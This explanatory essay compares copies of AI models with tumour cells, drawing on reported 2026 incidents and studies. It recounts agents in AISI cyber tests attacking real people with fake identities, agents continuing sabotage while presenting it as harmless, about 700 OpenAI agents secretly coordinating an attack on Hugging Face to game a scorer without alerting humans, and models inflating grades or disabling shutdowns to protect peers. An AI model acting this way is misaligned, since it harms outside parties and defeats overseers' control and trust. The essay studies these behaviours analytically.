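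### One exercise, 122 runs

Differences between runs can be more serious than different phrasings of a birthplace. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in one of two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

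Unsanctioned actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, but that figure combines models that behaved very differently. AISI attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining nine runs were therefore Mythos 5's, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same number.

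| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The absence of incidents in these 44 runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the runs were split among five models, about nine each. A model that misbehaved in one run in ten would still have a 39 per cent chance of completing nine runs without incident (0.9⁹). The conditions were also unusual, since AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity.

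The Mythos 5 runs shared the same weights, so weights can't explain why nine went wrong and 34 did not, though they can explain the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models. The runs used different computer networks, and in some, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, and an impossible task was also a trigger in a separate incident involving Hugging Face. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with the faulty instructions attempted the route the instructions prohibited. This count is separate from the nine runs that reached real people. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve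 the task properly.

The runs weren't entirely independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Because so many things varied at once, the original runs cannot separate the effects of context and chance.

### Replaying the worst run

Replays come closer to separating them. A researcher cuts off the record of a session at a chosen point, gives it to a new session of the same model, and watches what happens next. By changing only one part of the record, the researcher can measure what that part contributed. In October 2026 Anthropic and AISI each published replays of the worst run. Both simulated the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

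Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's results. In replays from early points in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time. Anthropic then added a note to the model's earlier reasoning saying that its actions might harm real people, and the figure fell to 13 per cent. The weights were the same in both sets of replays, so the change in context caused the drop.

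Once the attack was under way, context had much less effect. In replays that began in the middle or late stages, Mythos 5 stopped on its own 2 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent of the time when Anthropic edited the record to show that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to a kind of "momentum". The original attack had plenty of time to build momentum, since it ran through nine rounds of compaction, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026).

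In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) started from the moment when the model was about to submit the harmful code. They had the record compacted into a summary and added as many as 16 pieces of information to it, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They then either let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

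The added information changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. So two copies could start from the same summary, and the one that was asked a question would condemn the attack while the one that kept working would carry it out.

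Sixteen pieces of evidence had not changed what the model did, but when Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. They find it worrying that the figure was not zero. All 25 samples started from the same text and afterwards differed only in the random draws and the simulated responses, so the split between the 3 and the other 22 also gives an idea of how much chance matters. With so few samples, the true rate of attack could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

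The results of the two sets of replays appear to conflict on whether evidence of real people makes a difference, most likely because the edits came at different times. Anthropic's successful edit came before the attack began, while AISI made its edits when the plan was already in place. In Anthropic's late replays, the model's behavior was almost as hard to change as in AISI's. The kind of edit may also matter, because Anthropic put the warning into the model's own earlier reasoning and AISI put facts into a summary.

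History also affected the reasons the model gave. Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was a simulated character, and did so more often the longer it worked on the task. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, such as treating a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. Every one they found favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. They suspect "motivated reasoning" towards finishing the task, but say they would need details of the model's training to be confident.

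### When copies only look different

Two copies can behave differently even if their inclinations are similar. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios like the original exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outside party in 60 per cent of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four models tried in 1 per cent or less.

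When Mythos 5 did not carry out an attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle. For Opus 5 and several other models, the main reason was that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Some of the Mythos 5 copies that look well behaved in the count may therefore have been as ready to attack as the others but lacked an opportunity. The same may be true of some of the 34 uneventful runs in July.

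A copy's behaviour may also depend on whether it suspects a test. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of samples. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, whereas AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved better because they suspected a test. If so, part of the apparent improvement is an effect of context and could disappear when a copy sees no sign of a test.

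### Sabotage that someone else began

In the July record, the model was continuing something that a copy of the same model had started. UK AISI has also tested how models respond to misconduct they did not begin. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* placed four Anthropic models in the role of research agents inside an AI company and gave them whole tasks to do unsupervised, across 297 scenarios. None of the models sabotaged the research unprompted.

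The researchers then had a separate model write task histories in which an agent had already reasoned about sabotage and started on it. They cut each history at various points and gave it to the model under test as if it were that model's own past work. Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, actively continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. In 65 per cent of the cases where Mythos Preview continued and the history contained reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as harmless while its private reasoning showed otherwise, compared with between 5 and 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

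The gap between this 7 per cent and the 98 per cent of late replays in which Mythos 5 kept going doesn't show that models resist other agents' plans better than their own, because the two figures come from different models, tasks and kinds of history. The sabotage test is also limited because all four models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked, and because a copy may seldom meet a history like these in practice. UK AISI does point to one realistic route, a research environment in which one model takes over a task from another. The test does show that weights which produced no sabotage from a clean start produced some when the history already contained it.

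### How a difference in context differs from a mutation

A cancer cell's descendants keep its mutations wherever they go, whereas a difference between copies of a model that comes from context ends with the session and recurs whenever the context does. In the replays, most new sessions given an old context took up the old behaviour, which demonstrates the recurrence.

The contrast is easy to write down. Let *P*(*a* | θ, *c*) be the probability that a copy with weights θ and context *c* takes some action *a*. Two copies of one model have the same θ, so the difference between them is

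*P*(*a* | θ, *c*₁) − *P*(*a* | θ, *c*₂),

which is zero whenever *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the same. Sampling may still lead the two copies to act differently on a given occasion, but over many trials neither is more prone to the action than the other. For a cell, replace θ with its genome and *c* with its surroundings. Two cells in identical surroundings can still have different probabilities of dividing, because their genomes may differ.

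Changing a cell's surroundings or an AI copy's context suggests whether its behaviour depends on them or on its internal makeup. An AI copy restarted with a fresh context no longer behaves as it did before. If a tumour cell's behaviour depended only on its mutations, it should remain a tumour cell in any environment.

### Tumour cells in new surroundings

Some tumour cells contradict that prediction. In *Normal genetically mosaic mice produced from malignant teratocarcinoma cells* (1975), Mintz and Illmensee studied a mouse tumour made up partly of cells like those of an early embryo. Researchers had kept the tumour growing for eight years by transplanting it from mouse to mouse almost 200 times, and it was still highly malignant. Mintz and Illmensee injected some of its cells into mouse embryos a few days old, then let the embryos develop in foster mothers.

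The embryos grew into normal-looking mice. Of the first 14 that Mintz and Illmensee analysed, three had large numbers of tumour-derived cells across many unrelated tissues. Genetic markers distinguished these cells from the host's. They made the normal proteins for their tissues, including antibodies and the adult form of haemoglobin, and some formed working sperm. Mintz and Illmensee concluded that this cancer had arisen without mutation, from cells that had lost their normal place in a developing embryo and could become normal again when returned to one.

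The result is real but less general than it sounds. In the same year, Papaioannou, McBurney and colleagues injected tumour cells of the same broad type into early embryos (*Fate of teratocarcinoma cells injected into early mouse embryos*). They also found normal tissue descended from the tumour, but some of their mice developed tumours as well. Embryo-like tumours are also an unusually favourable case, because the cells Mintz and Illmensee used had a normal number of chromosomes and were already suited to life in an embryo. Most adult cancers carry several driver mutations, and a skin or lung tumour cell cannot simply join an embryo.

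Hochedlinger, Blelloch and colleagues ran a comparable test on an adult cancer in *Reprogramming of a melanoma genome by nuclear transplantation* (2004). They moved the nucleus of a mouse melanoma cell, which contains its DNA, into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, and grew embryonic stem cells from the result. Despite the melanoma's genetic damage, those stem cells could form many kinds of normal tissue in mice. But the mice developed cancer more often and sooner than the strain the melanoma came from. The new surroundings had changed how the cells behaved without removing the mutations, which could still lead to cancer later.

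### Tolerance without a mutation

Cancer cells with the same genes can also respond differently to a drug. Sharma, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *A chromatin-mediated reversible drug-tolerant state in cancer cell subpopulations*, gave lung cancer cells in a dish a very high dose of a drug that normally kills them. Nearly all died within days, but about 0.3 per cent survived, most of them without dividing. After the drug was removed, the survivors' descendants became sensitive again, and a second dose killed most of them. If the survivors had carried a resistance mutation, their descendants should have stayed resistant.

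Populations grown from a single sensitive cell also produced tolerant cells, which is hard to explain if the tolerant cells came from a rare mutant already present. Sharma and colleagues traced the tolerance to changes in how the cells package their DNA. These changes affect which genes are active without altering the DNA sequence. Drugs that interfered with this packaging killed the tolerant cells.

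Chance alone can also make identical cells behave differently. Spencer, Gaudet and colleagues (2009), in *Non-genetic origins of cell-to-cell variability in TRAIL-induced apoptosis*, exposed human cells to a protein that triggers self-destruction and filmed them. Sister cells that had just separated tended to die at nearly the same time. The more time had passed since they divided, the more their times of death differed, as their protein levels drifted apart. This looks much like two copies of a model that start from the same text and diverge word by word.

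Tumour cells differ through both mutation and context, so it is too simple to say that they differ through mutation while AI copies differ through context. They can also differ in how their DNA is packaged. A cell can pass its packaging pattern to its daughters, and the pattern can persist through multiple divisions before it fades, so it is more durable than a model's context but less durable than a mutation. The closest equivalent in an AI deployment is a file of notes that later sessions read.

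Cancer cells can also turn a temporary difference into a permanent one. Hata, Niederst and colleagues found that some drug-tolerant lung cancer cells without a resistance mutation survived treatment long enough for their descendants to acquire one (*Tumor cells can follow distinct evolutionary paths to become resistant to EGFR inhibition*, 2016). After that, stopping the drug no longer restored sensitivity. A copy of an AI model with frozen weights cannot make a temporary difference permanent by itself, however long its session lasts.

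Cancer cells and copies of a model therefore differ less sharply than "mutation against context" suggests, but the difference matters in practice. Changing a tumour's surroundings may make its cells less aggressive, though any driver mutations remain in those cells and their descendants. When an operator ends a misbehaving copy's session and deletes its notes, the copy's weights are identical to those of one that never misbehaved. But every copy still has the tendency to respond badly to the same context.

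## Can AI copies plan together in a way that tumour cells cannot?

Tumour cells can help one another, but unlike AI agents, they cannot make a plan. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The attack's implications for the comparison with cancer depend on how the agents came to act together.

Selection can produce cooperation, where a unit helps its neighbours because earlier units that helped in the same way left more descendants. Units can also make matching choices because they reason alike. Two copies of a model that face the same problem may reach the same answer without either knowing that the other exists. Finally, units can reach an agreement, which requires communication. One proposes a future action, another accepts, refuses or bargains, and what they do next depends on the reply.

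A cell that releases a growth factor changes what a neighbouring cell does, but this signalling is not agreement, because the neighbouring cell cannot turn down a proposal or promise something in return.

### How tumour cells help one another

A tumour cell uses what the body provides and neglects its duties to the body, but it often treats other tumour cells differently. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* (Capp, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) defines cooperation as social behaviour that benefits another individual and evolved at least partly because of that benefit. By this definition, two cells that happen to feed on each other's waste are not cooperating.

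Capp and colleagues describe a breast cancer in which one group of tumour cells secreted Wnt1, a protein that stimulates growth, and another group relied on that supply. The tumour reached its full size only when both were present. In a mouse model of small cell lung cancer, two cell types spread to other organs together, though neither could do so alone. Some drug-resistant bowel cancer cells release substances that help sensitive neighbours survive the drug too. Capp and colleagues caution that some such cases may not meet the strict definition of cooperation, because nobody has shown that the behaviour evolved for its effect on others.

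The most common explanation of how tumour cells cooperate assumes very little. If one clone leaks a growth signal as part of its ordinary activity and a neighbouring clone leaks a different one, both grow faster side by side than either would alone, so mixed patches come to make up more of the tumour. Tumour cells also carry the whole human genome, including the genes that healthy cells use to cooperate, and may simply switch some of these on in the wrong place. Reusing these genes could matter a great deal, because nearly every cancer dies with its patient and the next one has to develop cooperation from scratch.

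Cells that don't make a shared signal can exploit those that do. Suppose the signal raises every cell's growth by 20 per cent per round, but making it lowers a cell's own growth by 5 percentage points (both figures are invented). Makers then multiply by 1.15 each round and non-makers by 1.20, so after 20 rounds the ratio of non-makers to makers has risen by a factor of about 2.3, or (1.20/1.15)²⁰. If this continues, the signal runs short and all the cells grow more slowly. Capp and colleagues note that such exploiters may even drive the cooperating cells to extinction. Cells cannot foresee this, and the makers cannot agree to exclude the non-makers.

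### Why a cell gives itself up for the body

Healthy cells make much larger sacrifices, and Hamilton's rule, *r* × *b* > *c*, explains why. In an early colony whose cells could still leave and reproduce alone, suppose a cell that left would have 2 offspring (*c*). If it stayed and died protecting the colony, the others would have 3 more between them (*b*). Cells descended from one founder have a relatedness (*r*) of 1, so the benefit is 1 × 3 = 3, which exceeds the 2 offspring given up, and a gene for staying tends to spread. With *r* = ½, the benefit is only 1.5 and the gene tends to disappear.

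The death of a skin cell in a modern animal causes practically no loss of offspring in the next generation, because the cell's descendants would die with the body anyway. A gene that makes damaged skin cells destroy themselves can therefore spread even if it helps the germline only slightly.

The rule also helps to explain why the arrangement breaks down. Relatedness is calculated for the gene in question, and a new driver mutation exists in only one cell in the body. At that gene, the mutant's relatedness to its unmutated neighbours is 0, and 0 × *b* never exceeds a positive cost. If success is counted in daughter cells over one lifetime, selection no longer favours restraint for the neighbours' sake. Between members of the mutant clone, *r* is 1 again, which is one reason they may help each other.

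Hamilton's rule does not imply that copies of an AI model will sacrifice themselves for one another as skin cells do, even if we set *r* = 1 because their weights are identical. The rule predicts which inherited variants will become more common by comparing offspring gained and lost. A session has no offspring, and helping another session does not itself increase the number of future sessions that run on its weights, because the operator decides that number.

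How copies treat each other depends on their training and context. They might learn to help each other if training scored them on a joint result, or to ignore each other or compete if it scored each one separately. In either case, each copy would have the same weights as the others, so *r* would be 1 whether or not they had learned to help.

### Thinking alike without agreeing

Identical weights make matching choices likely. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents running on the same model one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could complete six jobs per round and server B two. The agents could not send messages, but they saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round.

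In each of the 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose server A, which completed six jobs and rejected ten. The ten rejected agents all switched to server B, which completed two, and the remaining eight all went back to A. Each group had finished eight jobs after two rounds, but could have finished all 16 in that time if the agents had spread their requests over both servers.

Ten agents changed course at the same moment only because they had drawn the same conclusion from the same report, though an observer who saw only the requests might suspect a conspiracy. The conclusion served them badly. In a later test, nine agents had one last chance to finish their jobs. If the other eight chose A, an agent that also chose A had a six-in-nine chance of finishing, while an agent that chose B was certain to finish. In all 24 groups of one model that had seen evidence that A was working, all nine agents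 chose A.

Two agents that could talk might have quickly agreed that one would take A and the other B. Ezaki and colleagues found that a small difference in context could break the symmetry without any communication. When they gave each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, two of the models spread their requests better and completed more jobs.

Matching choices still matter for safety, because copies inclined to keep quiet about misconduct may all do so even if none asks another to.

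### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI did much more than make matching choices. Three outside researchers investigated: two from METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

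From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity exercises. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a shared place to leave messages. Between the evening of 8 July and 13 July, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that OpenAI staff had traced such contact back to May and that the company had tried to stop it in early July.

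The exchange began when one agent correctly concluded that its exercise could not be solved in the permitted way and asked whether anyone had an idea. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Many of the agents had the same problem, since an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises were impossible as set.

The agents soon had a way to cheat, but reading the same research paper had led them to believe that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers and disqualify them. Much of what they did next, including the attack, was an attempt to learn how this scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. Hundreds of agents based their shared plans on this mistaken belief, and planning together did not correct it.

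The agents divided up the work. The one that posted the first message handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same exercise and far more computing budget left. The newcomer reasoned that it should find ways to delegate and not "own everything". While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 agents sampled at random had received work that originated with it. Other agents coordinated the attack itself and assigned participants to "lanes". Agents named an owner for shared work, asked others to hold off, and gave one another a veto. Some of these practices outlasted the agents that started them.

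Some of this could look like copies making matching choices independently. At least one convention for organising messages seems to have arisen twice independently. Agents also understood terse messages surprisingly easily, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because sender and reader were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. But the agents also made commitments and waited for replies, and an agreement, unlike a growth signal, can cover who acts if someone fails to turn up. In one team, the agent responsible for a shared file went silent just as the file disappeared. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It announced a countdown, heard no objection and replaced the file, and the owner later came back and thanked it.

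### What they risked, and why they joined

Several projects needed an agent to run an experiment that could wreck its own exercise and would mainly benefit others. Some agents tried to recruit candidates with little budget left. One agent promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise. Its reasoning suggests that it then went ahead. Another agent still had a very large budget but believed it had already spoiled its own chances, and concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

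That last remark has the same form as Hamilton's rule but uses different quantities. The sacrifice makes sense to the agent when *w* × *B* > *C*, where *B* is the number of other agents that the experiment can be expected to rescue, *C* is the agent's own chance of success if it abstains, and *w* is the weight it gives to another agent's success relative to its own. Suppose the experiment has a 1 in 100 chance of rescuing 200 others, so that *B* = 2, and *w* is 0.1. Then *w* × *B* is 0.2, so the agent should volunteer if it puts its own chance of success at 2 per cent, but not if it puts it at 50 per cent.

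Descent fixes *r*, but *w* depends on the agent's training and on what it has just read. A persuasive message can also change the agent's estimate of *B* or *C*. Many volunteers thought their own exercises were already lost, so they saw little risk in volunteering. One agent with more at stake withdrew from an experiment it had proposed, because it judged the risk to its own result too high for what the others would learn.

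Helping was also not the main reason agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one label allowed.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to its exercise, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Interest in shared resources or access | 66 |
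| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restoring or replacing the program in its exercise | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Nearly all of them wanted something that might also rescue their own exercise. Outside the attack, though, agents often shared discoveries that did not benefit them, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents free-riding on the others' work. Agents rarely made explicit trades, in which one did something on condition that another did the same.

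### Quarrels, one refusal and no alarm

The agents did not always coordinate well. Many ignored requests to hold off. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Another had explicitly asked others not to change a shared piece of work, and when it found that someone had, it suspected a reckless or hostile peer. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign important messages.

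Most agents understood that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom changed what they did. Of 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined. One explained, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. They came across this case and did not count refusals systematically, so there may have been others. Another agent continued the attack but avoided steps that could have damaged Hugging Face's machines. In a third case, the group's own rules stopped an agent from emailing a real researcher to request access to some data. The agent first sought the other agents' consent, and one vetoed the email as manipulation of an outsider.

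No agent alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 records found between three and six agents that considered it. They gave mundane reasons for not doing so, either that reporting was not their task or that they saw no easy way to do it. Some reported problems to the other agents instead, as though the group were the proper authority.

### How far the incident can be generalised

The exercises made cheating unusually attractive. An agent with an impossible task and days of computing time can do little except look for a way around the rules. OpenAI had also switched off its filters against dangerous cyber activity for the test. Ordinary deployments seldom combine these conditions.

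An OpenAI researcher also pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some settings. If that training taught them to treat a peer's request as a legitimate instruction, much of the behaviour could be a useful skill applied in the wrong place. Investigating this was outside the agreed scope. The explanation is plausible but not very reassuring, because AI companies want agents that collaborate. Hugging Face's chief executive told Forlini that, for this reason, he was "not so surprised" by the incident.

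Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part, did most of the analysis, because three people could not read that much text in six days on site. They made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that the result may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the activity was, and they cannot rule out deliberate deception. The evidence for the scale of the contact is stronger than the evidence for the motives, because the researchers had the messages themselves and traced nearly all of a random sample of 100 to the agents that wrote them.

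### Teams that cannot get organised

In other experiments, AI agents seem much less capable of joint action. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served several users with teams in which each user had an agent. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they could not.

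As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents running on some other models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per trial, but Opus 5 agents never did. In a simulated clinic where agents already shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81 per cent of urgent patients without direct messages and about 70 per cent with them.

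The agents in these teams served different people and competed for a resource that one agent could use only at another's expense. At OpenAI, the agents faced a common obstacle, and sharing a discovery with a hundred others did not make it less useful to the agent that found it. This probably explains much of the contrast. Leadership may explain some of the rest. Paliskara and colleagues found that adding a lead agent improved the budget-sharing teams at every size, and the OpenAI agents had also acquired coordinators.

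Even a shared goal does not guarantee that a team will protect what matters. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine, all running on the same model, to build a tool that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first target meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one sent home, the average cost would be at least $1,445.

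The experiment tested which goal the agents would sacrifice. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' tools caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, so a model's result on one task was a poor predictor of its result on the other.

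The agents in these teams had not agreed to neglect patients. Each agent kept to its part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, and less likely to fix a problem when they noticed one. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. That advantage shrank to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the finished tool, noticed the harm and tried to correct it. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety and give the whole team a written statement of what safety required. All five models came from Anthropic, and the lack of testing and correction explained the results of the news task less well.

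The agents at OpenAI may have stayed silent because of a similar gap in responsibility, as they reasoned that reporting was not their job. If so, agents that are good at pursuing a goal together can still be bad at taking charge of a problem no one has assigned to them.

The sepsis teams and the OpenAI agents also show that identical weights do little to determine whether copies cooperate. If the biological term "relatedness" were applied to them, it would be 1 within each sepsis team and among nearly all the attacking OpenAI agents. Yet some of the attackers gave up their own results for the group, while many sepsis agents would not look beyond their own piece of code.

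### Models that protect other models

AI models can be willing to help other AI systems even when those systems don't ask for help. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, tested eight models in simulated office work. A model had to grade another model or manage its files, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the model to prevent the shutdown, and it knew only how the two had worked together.

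All eight models sometimes protected the other model, for instance by inflating its marks or disabling the shutdown. They did so more for a cooperative peer, at rates of up to 99 per cent, but sometimes even for one they regarded as uncooperative. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Claude Haiku 4.5 often objected openly and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know what caused the behaviour.

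*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong, casts doubt on the idea that AI models protect each other out of loyalty. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, though some rates differed considerably from the original ones. It then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad mark. Across four models, the human received about as much protection as the AI had. A general reluctance to harm a colleague fits this result better than solidarity among AIs does.

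These tests also involve no joint action, since one model acts alone on behalf of another that takes no part and is usually not a copy of it. They show a tendency to act for other models which, whatever its source, could make agreement easier or lead a model to judge other models leniently.

### Exploiting one's own kind, or helping it

A cancer cell exploits cells that share nearly all its genes, and the body suffers because its cells have stopped cooperating. The copies at OpenAI cooperated, making some sacrifices to do so, and harmed Hugging Face and the developer whose limits they had broken. The second of the cancer argument's four premises is that units defect separately and without foresight, but these agents defected together, and many wrote beforehand that what they were about to do was not allowed.

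A tumour whose clones already help each other is a closer match to cooperating AI copies, but its cooperation can weaken over time. Cells that use the shared growth signal without making it leave more descendants, so exploitation can spread through the tumour. An AI agent that took advice and gave none would leave no descendants to inherit the habit, so agreement among copies is less likely to be gradually lost in this way.

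However, a coordinated group of agents can collapse much faster than a tumour, which has no coordinators to lose. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, probably because something outside shut them down. By then the attack's eleven most important coordinators had all gone, and activity dropped sharply even before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

Cutting off communication stops agents from making new agreements, but they can still make the same choices independently. Many of the OpenAI agents had started looking for ways to cheat before they found one another, because each had an impossible exercise and nearly all had the same weights. Better isolation would have kept them from pooling their discoveries, but they would still have been inclined to cheat.

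## Can one copy's behaviour be passed on and spread?

A tumour cell divides and passes on its mutations, whereas a misbehaving copy of a model has no offspring to continue its behaviour when its session ends. It can still affect later copies, for example by leaving them a note or message, or by producing text that a developer uses for training. The comparison with cancer therefore depends partly on whether later copies can inherit what it leaves behind and multiply it.

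### Three conditions

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, function or behaviour. Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates. Parents that contribute a lot to future generations tend to have offspring that do too, which Lewontin puts as "fitness is heritable". *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of evolution by natural selection. Lewontin's summary doesn't mention genes, so it can apply to anything that varies and leaves successors.

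Cancer cells meet all three conditions. *Cancer stem cells as ‘units of selection’* applies them to tumours and adds that a cell's capacity to keep dividing may matter greatly. If a mutant cell matures and wears away after two divisions, its mutation is lost too.

Copies that start with only their weights and a user's request meet the first condition because they vary, as the 43 Mythos 5 runs in AISI's exercise showed. They don't meet the others, because breaking the rules in one session does not normally lead to more sessions later, and a new session inherits nothing from earlier ones.

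The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey describes current language models as showing "persistence without descent". Developers retrain them and keep the improvements, but the models do not reproduce independently. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) contrasts this with the contagious cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, whose cells escaped their original hosts and now evolve as separate lineages. A copy with frozen weights has no comparable way to start its own lineage, but it can write text that could influence other copies.

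### Notes and instruction files

Many agents keep a file of notes that each new session on the same project reads when it starts. Operators also write instruction files that sessions read in the same way. A harmful line in either kind of file can affect every later session.

Software copies text almost without error, so a file is a more faithful record than DNA, but the behaviour it causes is less reliable. A later session reads an old line in the file alongside new instructions and may ignore it, and a session that tidies the file may delete it. If the line has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each rewrite (an invented figure), it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten and a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20. A file that sessions can read but not edit doesn't lose lines this way.

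The operator decides whether copies may write to the file and which sessions read it, and the copy chooses what to write within those limits. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) points to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one long run. Such an agent edits much of what its later stages inherit.

A bad note can affect one session after another in a single project for months without spreading to other projects. It spreads only if someone copies the file. For example, a programmer might share an instruction file that gets good results, and others might adopt it along with a line that encourages cheating. Such files would meet all of Lewontin's conditions, but people would be choosing which ones to copy.

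### Messages between copies

A message can reach copies that are already running. In the Hugging Face incident, agents adopted one another's conventions, and some of these outlasted the agents that introduced them. A recipient may forward a message word for word or paraphrase it. The sender chooses whom to tell, and each recipient chooses whether to act on the message and repeat it. The operator can close the channel if it knows the channel exists.

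A behaviour that passes from copy to copy in this way spreads like an infection. In an outbreak, some people usually have genes that help them resist. Copies of one model all have the same weights, so an argument that persuades one copy may well persuade many others in similar contexts. Only a copy's context can protect it, for example by including an instruction not to act on other agents' requests.

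### The goblin habit

Notes and messages don't change the weights, but the text that copies produce can change a later model's weights if a developer trains on it, as developers now routinely do. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example from ChatGPT, in which the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors.

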